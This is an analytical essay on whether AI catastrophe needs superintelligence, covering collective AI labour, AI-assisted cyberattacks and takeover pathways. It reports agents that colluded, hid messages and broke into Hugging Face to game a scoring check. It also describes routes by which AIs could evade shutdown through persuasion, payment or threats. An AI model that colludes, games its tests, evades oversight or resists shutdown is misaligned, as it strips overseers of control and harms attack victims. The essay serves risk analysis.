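# Whether AI catastrophes require superhuman intelligence, and how to reason about minds beyond our own

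## Catastrophe, superhuman intelligence and how the two questions connect

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable an AI would have to be before it could bring down a civilisation. Some think the danger comes from a machine far more intelligent than any human. *The Problem*, a document that urges governments to respond, describes human extinction as the expected outcome of building such a machine with anything like today's methods. Others think that focusing on such a machine is a distraction, and that a million programs would be enough if each were about as competent as a good engineer or biologist and all worked towards the same end.

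Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and he expects the AI companies to cause "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Even if the first claim is true, the second follows from it only if nothing short of superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. *The Problem* doesn't support that assumption, because it claims that superintelligence would be sufficient for extinction, which leaves open whether it is necessary.

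So one question is what each route to disaster requires of the AI. When a route involves a mind much smarter than ours, another question is how anyone could know what that mind would be able to do.

### Mass death, extinction and disempowerment

In this dispute, a catastrophe is harm on the scale of a civilisation, which can mean mass death, extinction or disempowerment, where humanity survives but can no longer steer what happens to it. Writers draw the boundary in different places. Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher, says the conventional discussion is about events that either kill everyone or cripple civilisation beyond recovery. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, counts extinction and the collapse of civilisation, meaning a profound loss of technological capacity. His definition excludes a world where factories still run and people are healthy but human decisions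 no longer matter.

The differences matter because the three outcomes require different abilities. Mass death can come from something with no intelligence, such as a pathogen. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points to smallpox among the Aztecs and the Black Death in Europe. Deliberately making such a pathogen, or obtaining an existing one, does take intelligence.

Extinction is harder to cause. An asteroid could do it by sheer force, but an agent that set out to do it would have to reach people on remote islands and in bunkers, and stop any survivors from rebuilding. An attacker may be able to kill 90% of people without knowing how to find the rest.

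AI could disempower humanity without killing anyone. If an AI seized power, it would have to overcome human opposition and then keep control, which seems to depend more on strategy and persuasion than on biology. But disempowerment might also happen without a seizure of power, and without any single system having to outwit people. Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" route, an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions interact and gradually push society past critical thresholds.

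Disempowerment is also not obviously the mildest of the three. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility". He asked readers to think of the ways humans treat animals, and imagined human-equivalent minds surviving as components in larger systems, some of them used only to process signals.

Ability is also only part of what makes an agent dangerous. Sotos separates the "central system", the mind that decides, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories, networks and words. Stalin had an ordinary human brain, but he used the Soviet security apparatus to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938, which he could not have done in Switzerland. A superintelligence with no channel to the outside world, not even a text channel, would harm nobody. Any estimate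 of how smart an AI must be to cause a given catastrophe therefore depends on an assumption about what people have already connected it to.

### Faster, more numerous or better

Human-level AI means an AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do from a computer. Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The second definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared superintelligence with the best human minds, and his later book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

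Bostrom split superintelligence into three forms, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

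Speed is the easiest to picture. In a passage of Bostrom's that appears in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The drawback, in the same passage, is that the outside world seems nearly to stop for the faster mind, and a dropped teacup takes hours to reach the carpet. If such a mind needed to grow a bacterial culture for an experiment, the wait would feel very long.

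Collective superintelligence is good at work that divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives an example of work that does not. A person working at ten times normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. A participant in the discussion under the guide added that there may be a thousand times as many trained composers now as in the eighteenth century, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that the early composers and scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Either way, a group needs more than numbers to be a collective superintelligence, because its parts have to work together well enough for the whole to outperform everything else.

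Two decades before Bostrom's book, Vinge drew a related distinction between "weak superhumanity" and "strong superhumanity". Weak superhumanity is fast thinking, and it corresponds closely to Bostrom's speed form. Vinge illustrated it by asking the reader to imagine being locked at home with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, as ours differs from a dog's. To show that speed alone would not produce such a mind, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

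Strong superhumanity is closest to Bostrom's quality form, though the fit is loose, since Vinge expected a strongly superhuman mind to be a society of very competent parts. The two writers also seem to disagree about whether one form can lead to another. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom held that the three forms are directly good at different tasks but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually produce the others. Vinge's dog looks like a counterexample, since speeding up its mind never improves the quality of its thinking. The likely way to reconcile them is that humans, unlike dogs, can study minds and design new ones, so a fast human could build a better thinker. If that is right, human-level AI may be the point at which one form can start to produce the others, and someone who accepts the weak form can't easily dismiss the strong one as a separate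 fantasy.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes a counterargument from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that exponentially growing complexity might limit humans and machines alike. Computers might then become as smart as people, with quick access to far more knowledge, but get no smarter. This would rule out the quality form of superintelligence, but not the forms based on speed and numbers.

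### Why "superhuman" is not one threshold

The opening dispute over one godlike machine versus a million competent programs is partly about whether to count the programs as one system or many. A million human-level programs that cooperate well could meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, likewise allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel. People can therefore disagree about whether the same system is superhuman because some judge the whole and others judge its parts. It is clearer to use "human-level" only for what each program can do alone. The remaining disagreement is whether a catastrophe would require any of the programs to think of something no human could.

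People also set different thresholds for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI as matching the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is well below the level of a skilled professional. Their superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matched human experts in every field without surpassing them in any would fall between the two definitions, though they say it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too. Most people would worry about such a system if it were hostile.

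A formal measure doesn't provide a line between human and superhuman intelligence either. Genewein and colleagues draw on the Legg–Hutter score, which defines intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The score rises smoothly, with no jump at the limit of human ability. Because it is an average, two systems could have the same score even if one was brilliant at virology and the other at chess, a difference that matters when assessing the risk of a pandemic.

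Real systems have that kind of uneven profile. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. As an example of the models' strengths, they cite AI work that, without human direction, found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the patches. But Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that an AI can pass the bar exam, which is largely a test of recall, and still be no substitute for a lawyer.

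Kaplan thinks that intelligence is a judgment, more like beauty than a quantity, and that a ban on superintelligence would have nothing definite to forbid because no test separates superintelligent systems from present ones. The economist Robin Hanson has a similar view of intelligence. According to Brundage, he regards it as a name for being better at many mental tasks through having many good mental modules. On this basis, Hanson doubted that one project could race ahead of the rest of the world.

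Kaplan may well be right about the scale, but that is little reason for comfort. If there is no general threshold for superintelligence, there is also none below which an AI is safe. The danger depends on whether an AI has the particular abilities that a particular catastrophe requires. Sotos calls a system that far exceeds humans in only one or a few domains a "savant". His examples are a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold, and the second would clearly be more useful to a poisoner.

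### Plans people can describe and plans they cannot

Anyone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe will eventually be asked how. One reader commenting on Newport's essay complains that the alarming stories never explain how an AI with no physical presence would destroy the crops or spread a disease. The question is reasonable, and both available kinds of answer have problems.

Bostrom's book gives a complete scenario, in which a hostile superintelligence designs a lethal microbe and then recruits or tricks people into making it. Sotos replies that hostile humans could do the same, and sooner, with specialised software and their own laboratories. He points out that software that good at biology cannot arrive later than superintelligence, because a superintelligence must by definition excel at biology too.

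He also tries to work out how much a superintelligence would add to the danger. Let $N$ independent actors each have the ability to end civilisation, and let each do so in a given year with probability $P$. Civilisation then gets through a year with probability $(1-P)^N$, and its median remaining lifetime in years is

$$LD_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{N \ln(1-P)}$$

With 3,000 capable molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million chance for each, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same $P$ shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

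This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also considers a far more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. Adding that machine to the world of 3,000 biologists cuts the median in his formula from 231 years to about 13. He replies that 50,000 capable humans are a nearer and more likely prospect than software with the goal of killing everyone. He may be right, but that is a forecast, and the formula provides no evidence for it.

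Kaplan makes the same observation more calmly. He accepts that AI could help to design deadly viruses, but says the risk is "just as real without it". Sotos takes this as a reason to secure laboratories at once, while Kaplan takes it as a reason not to single out AI. The observation supports only a narrower conclusion, that this particular route to catastrophe does not need a superintelligence. AI could still add to the risk, because people may be able to perform every step of a plan but lack the strategic advantage, in speed or coordination, to carry out the whole.

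Suppose the answer has a gap, a step where the AI does something no human has thought of. Vinge believed that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, the kind of mind people can say least about, and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt an "opaque wall" across the future. Critics see such a gap as an appeal to magic. Newport calls talk of self-improving machines a rhetorical crutch for discussing science fiction without the technical details, and he mocks the AI companies for trying to summon "a digital God".

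The charge is fair against anyone who assumes a superintelligence can do whatever their scenario requires. Genewein and colleagues, who take superintelligence seriously, warn that it would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or rearrange matter with tiny robots. But our inability to describe a step in a scenario is weak evidence that the step doesn't exist, since a rabbit can be caught in a snare it could never have described. This shows that a smarter mind can use methods its victims would never think of, but not that any such method would be enough to end a civilisation.

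Once the storyteller replaces the unknown step with a named microbe and a list of suppliers, the story no longer sounds like magic, but Sotos's reply then applies to it. Naming the step also changes the kind of evidence that could settle the matter. Virologists and security officials can check a named microbe against what laboratories can make and what their controls would catch. For a step that nobody can name, the evidence has to be indirect, such as the record of what happens when machines already outperform the people they work with or play against.

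## Whether a plan that people can describe is a plan that people could carry out

Sotos's reply to the story of the lethal microbe was that hostile humans could carry out the same plan. He had particular reasons for saying so, to do with laboratories and specialised software. It is tempting, though, to turn his reply into a general rule about any story in which a superintelligence causes a catastrophe:

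1. People can describe how the catastrophe would happen.
2. Whatever people can describe uses only means that people understand.
3. So human ability is enough to carry it out.

If this reasoning were sound, nobody could give a convincing example of a catastrophe that requires superhuman intelligence, because any example clear enough to convince people would prove that humans could cause it themselves.

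People may be able to describe a plan that they couldn't carry out, partly because a description can name a result and leave out the means. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can describe the winning plan in many endgames as "push the pawn through". The plan may be correct, but a beginner who tries it against a strong player will still fail, because nearly all the difficulty is in choosing each move while the opponent resists. Similarly, people can understand what it would mean to "gain access to the network" without knowing how to do it.

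H. G. Wells described an atomic bomb in a novel of 1914, some thirty years before anyone built one. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how someone with advanced AI might come to dominate the world, that Wells knew from the physics of his day that radium holds a great deal of energy. He saw that releasing such energy much faster would make a terrible weapon, but he didn't know how to do it. Pimpale finds the case encouraging, since it suggests that people can identify dangerous technologies in advance. The case also shows that people can describe a plan without being able to carry it out, because Wells's readers could follow a plan that nobody in 1914 could have executed.

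Humans did build the bomb in the end, as a defender of the inference might point out, but that only shows how much "could" depends on the time allowed. An AI that did thirty years of physics in one year would have an ability that no human group had in that year, even if people would eventually have found every one of its results.

The inference can also fail when the description is complete. A burglar can try the handle of any door in a city, but he can't try every door in one night because he lacks the speed and the accomplices. Other plans need close coordination among thousands of participants, the patience to repeat a dull task for years, or labour so cheap that a tiny chance of success is worth paying for.

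People could probably carry out a plan they can describe if the description names the means at every step, people have already performed each step, and the whole plan fits within the time, staff and money of some real group. Whether the microbe story meets those conditions is a question about biology, which Bostrom's ability to write the story doesn't settle.

### When the superintelligence does nothing superhuman

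Storytellers can make the opposite mistake, by putting a superintelligence in charge of a plan that doesn't need one. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws a flowchart of a sudden loss of control, based on a work of fiction, in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humans go extinct. Chin observes that arguments for this kind of takeover usually present disaster as the default result once a superintelligence exists, without describing a physical pathway.

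People already build drones, and someone with access to a sophisticated laboratory carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. So putting a superintelligence at the top of the flowchart is not evidence that the plan requires one. The plan might still require one, since "creates bioweapons" is as coarse a description as "push the pawn through", and killing everyone would take much more than making a weapon.

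One way to check whether a plan requires superintelligence is to replace the superintelligence with a well-funded government, or with several thousand programs of ordinary human ability, and look for the first step that fails. If no step fails, the plan doesn't require superintelligence. If one does, the plan calls for a better mind only if the substitute couldn't work out what to do, not if it just couldn't do it fast enough.

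### Major advantages, decisive advantages and crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala thinks the usual story overstates how much power an AI would need to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead, in technology or anything else, big enough for complete world domination. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala adds a lower level, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more. That threshold is low by the standards of this debate, since the First World War met it without ending civilisation.

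The lower level matters because an AI can do enormous damage without ending up in charge. For example, an attack could destroy both most of humanity and the AI that launched it. Sotala also describes several AIs each preparing to take over. The longer one of them waits, the more likely it is that another moves first, so an AI may do better to act even if its chance of success is slim. A failed attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people and disrupt institutions so badly that they would be less able to handle the next out-of-control AI.

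Even a decisive advantage need not come from better thinking. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* lists four ways AIs might gain one, and only the intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a smarter successor, relies on better minds. In another, someone discovers an efficient algorithm when powerful hardware is already plentiful, so thousands or millions of AIs can suddenly run on that hardware. AIs might also design ever faster machines to run on, or people might save money by handing AIs one job after another.

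Sotala uses the term "crucial capabilities" for the specific abilities that make a catastrophe possible even if the AI is unremarkable at everything else. People worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have whatever abilities a takeover requires. Sotala considers an AI with those abilities "and only those". He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and says there are no doubt others. In the full chapter, he writes that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

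Crucial capabilities may be hard to test for. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on "cognitive superpowers", an AI with some narrow skills could use them to produce others. An AI that was poor at persuasion but very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. Testing only for persuasion would then miss the research ability that let it do so.

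Sotala uses a nuclear arsenal to show how little intelligence a catastrophe can take. Whoever has the authority to use one can already start a world war, "no superhuman smarts needed". That person's power, like Stalin's, depends on a chain of command that obeys. An AI could get such power by theft or deception, but people could also give it to the AI. Sotala lists reasons why they might, including commercial pressure and misplaced confidence that a system is safe. He also imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but has been right so often that no manager will risk their job by going against it.

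### Why the threshold moves

Sotala thinks that a crucial capability has no fixed danger level that could be measured once. For example, how skilled a biological attacker must be depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

Computer security works the same way. Suppose an AI can exploit only published software flaws. A company that installs every fix on the day it appears has little to fear from that AI. If, a year later, the company is three months behind on fixes, the same AI can get in, even though it has learned nothing new. Conversely, better defences can make a dangerous ability harmless.

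The tools around an AI can change too. In November 2026 Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described attackers using older, freely available models, such as the Chinese-made DeepSeek, that were no longer impressive on their own. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that the attackers had combined them with a "harness", software that guides a model through a task, manages its memory and determines when a human needs to step in. A safety test of the model alone would have missed much of what it could do with a good harness.

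### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

That autumn provided an unusually clear test of the inference that if people can describe a plan, they can carry it out. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security teams had built to test their own defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

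The officials said that none of the weaknesses were new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes them as saying that the tools give a typical attacker "no new capability", but they also wrote of "an uplift in capability". The two remarks are compatible if the first is about which techniques an attacker has and the second is about how much the attacker can do with them. The table lists what a plan might require and compares the attacks with each requirement.

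| Requirement | What the autumn attacks involved | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Known weaknesses, most of which owners could still fix | Little or nothing |
| Speed | Rapid searches followed at once by attempts to break in | Forgotten keys and unprotected connections found in minutes, where they might once have lain unnoticed for years |
| Number | Attempts on all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession | Exhaustive searching, with immediate learning from each failure |
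| Coordination | Dozens of separate groups, with no need to act together | A harness that organised the steps within each attack |
| Cost | Cheap open models or stolen access | Persistent attacks at a price that made many more targets worth trying |

One of Loui's cases, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, shows how little detail a workable description needs. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it which services to examine or how to scout the network. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets an outsider run commands on a database. A human expert could have done this too, but the person who wrote the instruction may not have been one. If so, the AI supplied all the expertise needed to get from the description to the result.

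So the inference is correct about the individual attacks but wrong about the campaign, because it is based only on the novelty row, where AI added almost nothing, and the rise came from the other rows. Similarly, the NCSC had forecast in an earlier assessment that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and that attacks on systems without the latest fixes would increase.

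It is less clear how much the total number of attacks has risen, because some attackers may be using AI for work they used to do by hand. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms no longer have the capacity to help everyone who asks, and that AI is blamed for this, though others in the trade disagree. The consequences ranged from outages to compromised systems, far short of a catastrophe, and the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The frameworks are easy to detect because they generate a lot of suspicious traffic, although the NCSC warns that future ones might be stealthier.

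A week later, new test results made the novelty row look less secure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", or simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have now broken into a much better protected network in every run that finished, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The designers had not planted a way into that network. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, so the public versions would not necessarily do the same.

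KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, a news report on the result, adds that the two models worked much as human security researchers do, checking their guesses about the network and writing software for the job as they went. AISI calls this original research and had not seen it in its ranges before. Here "original" means that the models found a route nobody had laid out for them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168, and its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A skilled human team might well have found the route too, so the result is evidence of cheap expertise more than of methods beyond human reach.

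The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The NCSC still thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British corporate networks, and it expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027. A network that is safe today from a criminal with a free model may therefore be unsafe next year, even if nothing about the network changes. The NCSC says any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

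### Modelling a pathway step by step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends choosing a plausible pathway from an AI's ability to a real harm, dividing it into measurable steps, and estimating a value for each step. If one ability turns out to make a whole pathway possible, defenders can concentrate on that ability, which gives Sotala's idea a practical use.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Their models have four factors: the number of attackers $N$, the attempts each makes per year $A$, the probability $p$ that an attempt succeeds, and the damage $D$ from each success. In its simplest form, the expected damage per year is

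$$H = N \times A \times p \times D$$

The real models use ranges of values instead of single numbers and represent an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed.

AI can make attacks much more damaging without any new technique, as some invented numbers illustrate. If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the attempts each one makes, the expected damage rises sixfold. Greater competence at familiar steps can matter even more. An attack with five steps, each with an even chance of success, works about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80%, the attack works about 33% of the time, though the steps are still ones that people understand and sometimes manage.

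Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one of their models and used language models to simulate expert judgments on a larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one while the number of attacks has no upper limit. Still, the speed and volume of attacks stood out a year later. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. Their models also measure annual economic damage, so they would need many more steps to describe the end of a civilisation.

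Chin tries to trace pathways all the way to catastrophe for six kinds of risk, using causal flowcharts, but doesn't assign probabilities. In September 2025, Chin found no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon. AI had made steps on known routes easier or open to more people, much as it later did for hackers.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on the best current method. They write that most work on catastrophic AI risk still consists of scenarios without probabilities. They take inspiration from a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, which broke a major accident into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. That method suits a reactor because engineers can list most of the ways one might fail, but nobody has such a list for a general-purpose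 AI that works in open-ended settings. A risk model may therefore show that ordinary abilities are enough for one of the pathways it lists, but a low total probability across those pathways is weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, because the AI might find another pathway.

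## Human-level AI in very large numbers

Some pathways to catastrophe require only abilities that people already have, but in far greater quantity. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described one in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside why AIs would want to do this and considered who would win if people, for some odd reason, kept building AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity.

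His argument has four steps:

1. Training a human-level AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it.
2. So whoever trains the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run on less of it, so their numbers could grow into the billions.
4. A coordinated population that rivals humanity in numbers and resources could defeat it, even if no copy is smarter than a person.

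To illustrate the last step, Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming. However, the comparison leaves out the option of cutting the AIs' power, which we wouldn't have with people on another planet.

### The calculation

Karnofsky bases his figures on the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation a human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that one copy uses $10^{14}$ operations per second. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so the number of copies that could run for a year is

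$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{8}$$

or roughly 300 million. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

If anything, the last comparison understates the amount of work, because a copy can run for all 8,760 hours of a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000. The copies would work as many hours as about 1.4 billion full-time employees.

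But the result is a ratio of two guesses, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the biological anchors report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would give about 32 million copies. He points out that the report's central assumptions together would give a larger population than his, because they also imply that training takes much more computing power.

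### What existing hardware could run

Estimates no longer have to rely on a forecast of 2036, because there is now a lot of hardware to count. Epoch AI, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), estimated that OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. Dividing this by the number of tokens a "digital worker" needs for a day's work gives the number of workers.

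That second number is hard to estimate. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that would take a person an hour, which works out to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

| Tokens used per working day | Basis | Digital workers at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
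| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 80 million |
| 800,000 | Software tasks, low end | 24 million |
| 8 million | Software tasks, high end | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. Karnofsky's figure of $10^{14}$ operations per second would give about 1.2 million copies on the same hardware.

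A model that thinks longer before answering usually gives better answers, but the table also shows that if it uses ten times as many tokens, the same chips can support only a tenth as many workers. A company must therefore choose between having more workers and having more careful ones, and the largest counts assume workers who think no more than people do.

Longer thinking also weakens the link between training a model and being able to run many copies of it. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, one reader suggested as a rule of thumb that spending as much on running a model as on training it produces about as many tokens as the training data contained. If a company trained a model on 100 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the same budget would then pay for about 1.1 million digital workers for a year at human thinking speed, or about 34,000 at 8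 million tokens a day. Both are far below 300 million. The reader allowed that the rule could fail if companies relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates much of its own training material by trial and error. Companies have since done this on a large scale, which makes training more expensive and so raises the number of workers that a budget equal to the training cost could run.

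The world has far more hardware than any one training run needs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the supply it counted, could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a large open model at the end of 2025. The low figure applies when the model has to keep a lot of text in view, as agents do on long tasks, and the high figure to short requests. The high figure would support about 7 billion AI workers thinking at human speed, and the low figure would support about 5 million using 8 million tokens a day each.

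That range is too wide to show whether AIs already rival humanity in number, but growth will soon matter more than the starting point. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026. However, most of this capacity is already in use, so a hostile population of this size would have to take chips from paying customers, who would presumably report the disruption.

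These workers are not yet human-level at every task either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The Center for AI Safety found in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that Fable 5 could complete 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a professional's standard, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. Karnofsky's argument starts from an AI that can do anything a remote worker can, and at this rate of improvement that AI may not be far off.

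### Whether the copies would work together

Several hundred million AI workers are a threat only if enough of them want the same thing and can organise to get it. One critic in the LessWrong discussion doubted that they could. The critic argued that companies would use AIs to supervise their other AIs, and that AIs with different owners would have no special insight into one another. Any method that let AIs trust each other would also help their overseers. For example, if the AIs plotted by email, an overseer could pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

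One reply in the essay's defence was that the critic assumed powerful methods for controlling AIs, which nobody can take for granted. Another was that it would be unnerving if the main protection against catastrophe were that AIs able and individually willing to defeat humanity would fail to team up.

An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and aimed to get the scoring program to pass them anyway.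 Most of the agents whose reasons METR examined joined the break-in at least partly to learn how the scoring worked.

The agents soon took on roles, though nobody had assigned them any. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others took charge of particular jobs, and the group developed conventions for telling each other to wait or stop. METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn something, occasionally after other agents pressured them. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% joined the break-in. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work.

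So AIs can cooperate at length without anyone arranging it, which is a serious problem for the view that mutual distrust would stop them. But these agents had unusually good reasons to trust each other. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the *Brief independent investigation*, writes that one internal OpenAI model was the main participant, while a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Most of the agents were therefore near-copies with similar tasks, working for the same company. They often understood each other's very terse messages, which METR suggests may be because they were so alike. The incident supports Karnofsky's picture of one system's copies acting together, but it is little evidence about whether Google's AIs would side with OpenAI's.

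The agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to overthrow humanity. Many recognised that the break-in was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but most carried on.

The agents often worked together poorly. One gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky step and then treated their silence as permission. Agents also quarrelled over shared work. Their biggest mistake was spending days on ways around a check that OpenAI wasn't running. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours and could have submitted those. Hundreds of agents believed in the check because they had relied on the same research paper. Near-copies may be especially bad at noticing each other's mistakes. Karnofsky's population would also be about 250,000 times as large as this group of 1,200, whose message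 board was already so crowded that some agents set up private mailboxes.

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, takes the incident much more seriously than its modest aim might suggest. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she judges that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. That group could then recruit more capable successors and gradually take control of the company. One reader asked what would come after that, and doubted that most of the possible methods of takeover would exist so soon. Cotra's percentage describes how far the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness had advanced, without a comparable gain in physical power.

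### Switching off the hardware

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by turning off the computers they run on, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. The AIs could persuade, pay or threaten people into renting servers for them, or appear to be working for a company while using its machines for something else. Once they had a safe base, they could expand it until governments hesitated to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries. By then AIs might also be running much of the economy and some of the weapons, so switching them all off would be extremely disruptive.

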